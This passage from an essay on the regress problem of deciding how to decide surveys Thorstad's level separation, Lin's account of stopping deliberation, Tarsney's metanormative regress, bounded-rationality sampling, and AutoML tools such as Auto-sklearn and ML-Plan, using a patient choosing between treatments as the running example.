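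Thorstad's own solution, "level separation", is to judge each level directly by expected utility. Simulating 100 lives is rational if no other method has a higher expected utility, counting the time and effort it takes. Staying is irrational, because the operation has a higher expected utility. Both judgements can be true, since they concern different choices. Thorstad adds that we should pay more attention to how people decide. A mother may take out a loan she can't repay because urgent problems use up all her attention. Borrowing was a mistake, but whether she deserves help depends partly on whether she divided her attention as well as she could.

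Thorstad says of the regress that people face decision problems at several levels at once, but probably only at the first few, because nobody can deliberate at level 12. Each problem has its own answer, which at high levels may be to do nothing, and the agent doesn't need a single solution that covers all levels.

In the notes, Thorstad replies to comments from referees. One suggested applying the argument only to well-behaved problems, such as Savage's small worlds. Thorstad disagrees but lets readers limit the argument in this way. Another raised cases in which no option is best. Thorstad replies that we could drop the requirement to maximize in such cases, or keep it and accept that every choice is irrational. In reply to a third, Thorstad accepts that level separation may describe only one important kind of rationality among several.

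Level separation also gives little guidance at the moment of choice. A patient who has run a sensible number of simulations and finds that staying comes out ahead cannot know that staying is the irrational choice. The judgement that it is irrational is useful to an observer with more computing power, or to someone writing guidelines for later patients.

### Explaining the stop and justifying it

In everyday life people stop deliberating at some level, and Lin asks what makes this rational in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*. On Lin's account, stopping is justified once further deliberation is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available acts. The agent doesn't have to prove that stopping is best, so this condition doesn't require another level of deliberation.

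The argument depends mostly on the word "obviously". We can hardly blame a wrongly confident patient for seeing no obvious benefit in checking, but they would still have done better to check. Lin also connects stopping to adaptive rationality, the idea that a method can be rational because it suits the agent's environment, even if the agent has never examined it.

A similar regress arises when people are unsure which principles to follow. A patient might be unsure whether to maximize expected utility or Buchak's risk-weighted version, then unsure how to act on that uncertainty, and so on. Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* argues that we can avoid a vicious regress only by accepting at least one principle that applies to everyone, whatever they believe about it. The same seems true of methods. If every method needs the agent's prior approval, no method can be justified, so at some level a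 method must be good enough to use without that approval.

Fixed rules, habits and learned policies can end deliberation in this way, because the agent follows them without choosing them each time. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes a simple example in which an agent draws options at random, favouring those that past experience suggests are good, and takes the first one that passes a test. The test is partly random, but better options are more likely to pass, and a single number controls how strict it is. In a simulation with a million options, a stricter test led to better choices but made the agent examine more options. Someone still has to set the number, but they don't have to do it before every decision.

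Working software often combines some metareasoning with fixed limits. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) discusses programs that choose a learning method for a dataset. These programs have to train a model to evaluate each method, so they usually work within a time limit. Auto-sklearn starts with methods that did well on earlier data. ML-Plan decides when to stop looking for new methods and re-examine the most promising ones. Neither program needs another level of reasoning to choose how it makes these decisions, because that is already fixed in its code. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that the decisions existing tools make are provably optimal.

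Rules and habits explain why agents act after limited computation, but they don't automatically justify the choice. The volunteers studied by Huys and colleagues pruned about as often when it lost them money as when it didn't. The habit ended their deliberation equally well in both cases, but it was a good way to plan only when it didn't lose them money.

Evidence can justify a rule by showing that it leads to good choices in situations like the present one without taking too much time or computation. Collecting this evidence takes effort too, but the agent needn't do it again for every decision, and someone else may already have done it. This doesn't satisfy a sceptic who wants a justification for trusting the evidence, but all reasoning from experience has that problem.

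The patient can use such evidence even though they choose between the two treatments only once, because a rule like "get a second opinion, then decide within a week" applies to many decisions. Their own experience may not help them much in judging the rule, since they never find out how life would have gone with the other treatment. A hospital could learn much more by comparing groups of similar patients who followed different rules.
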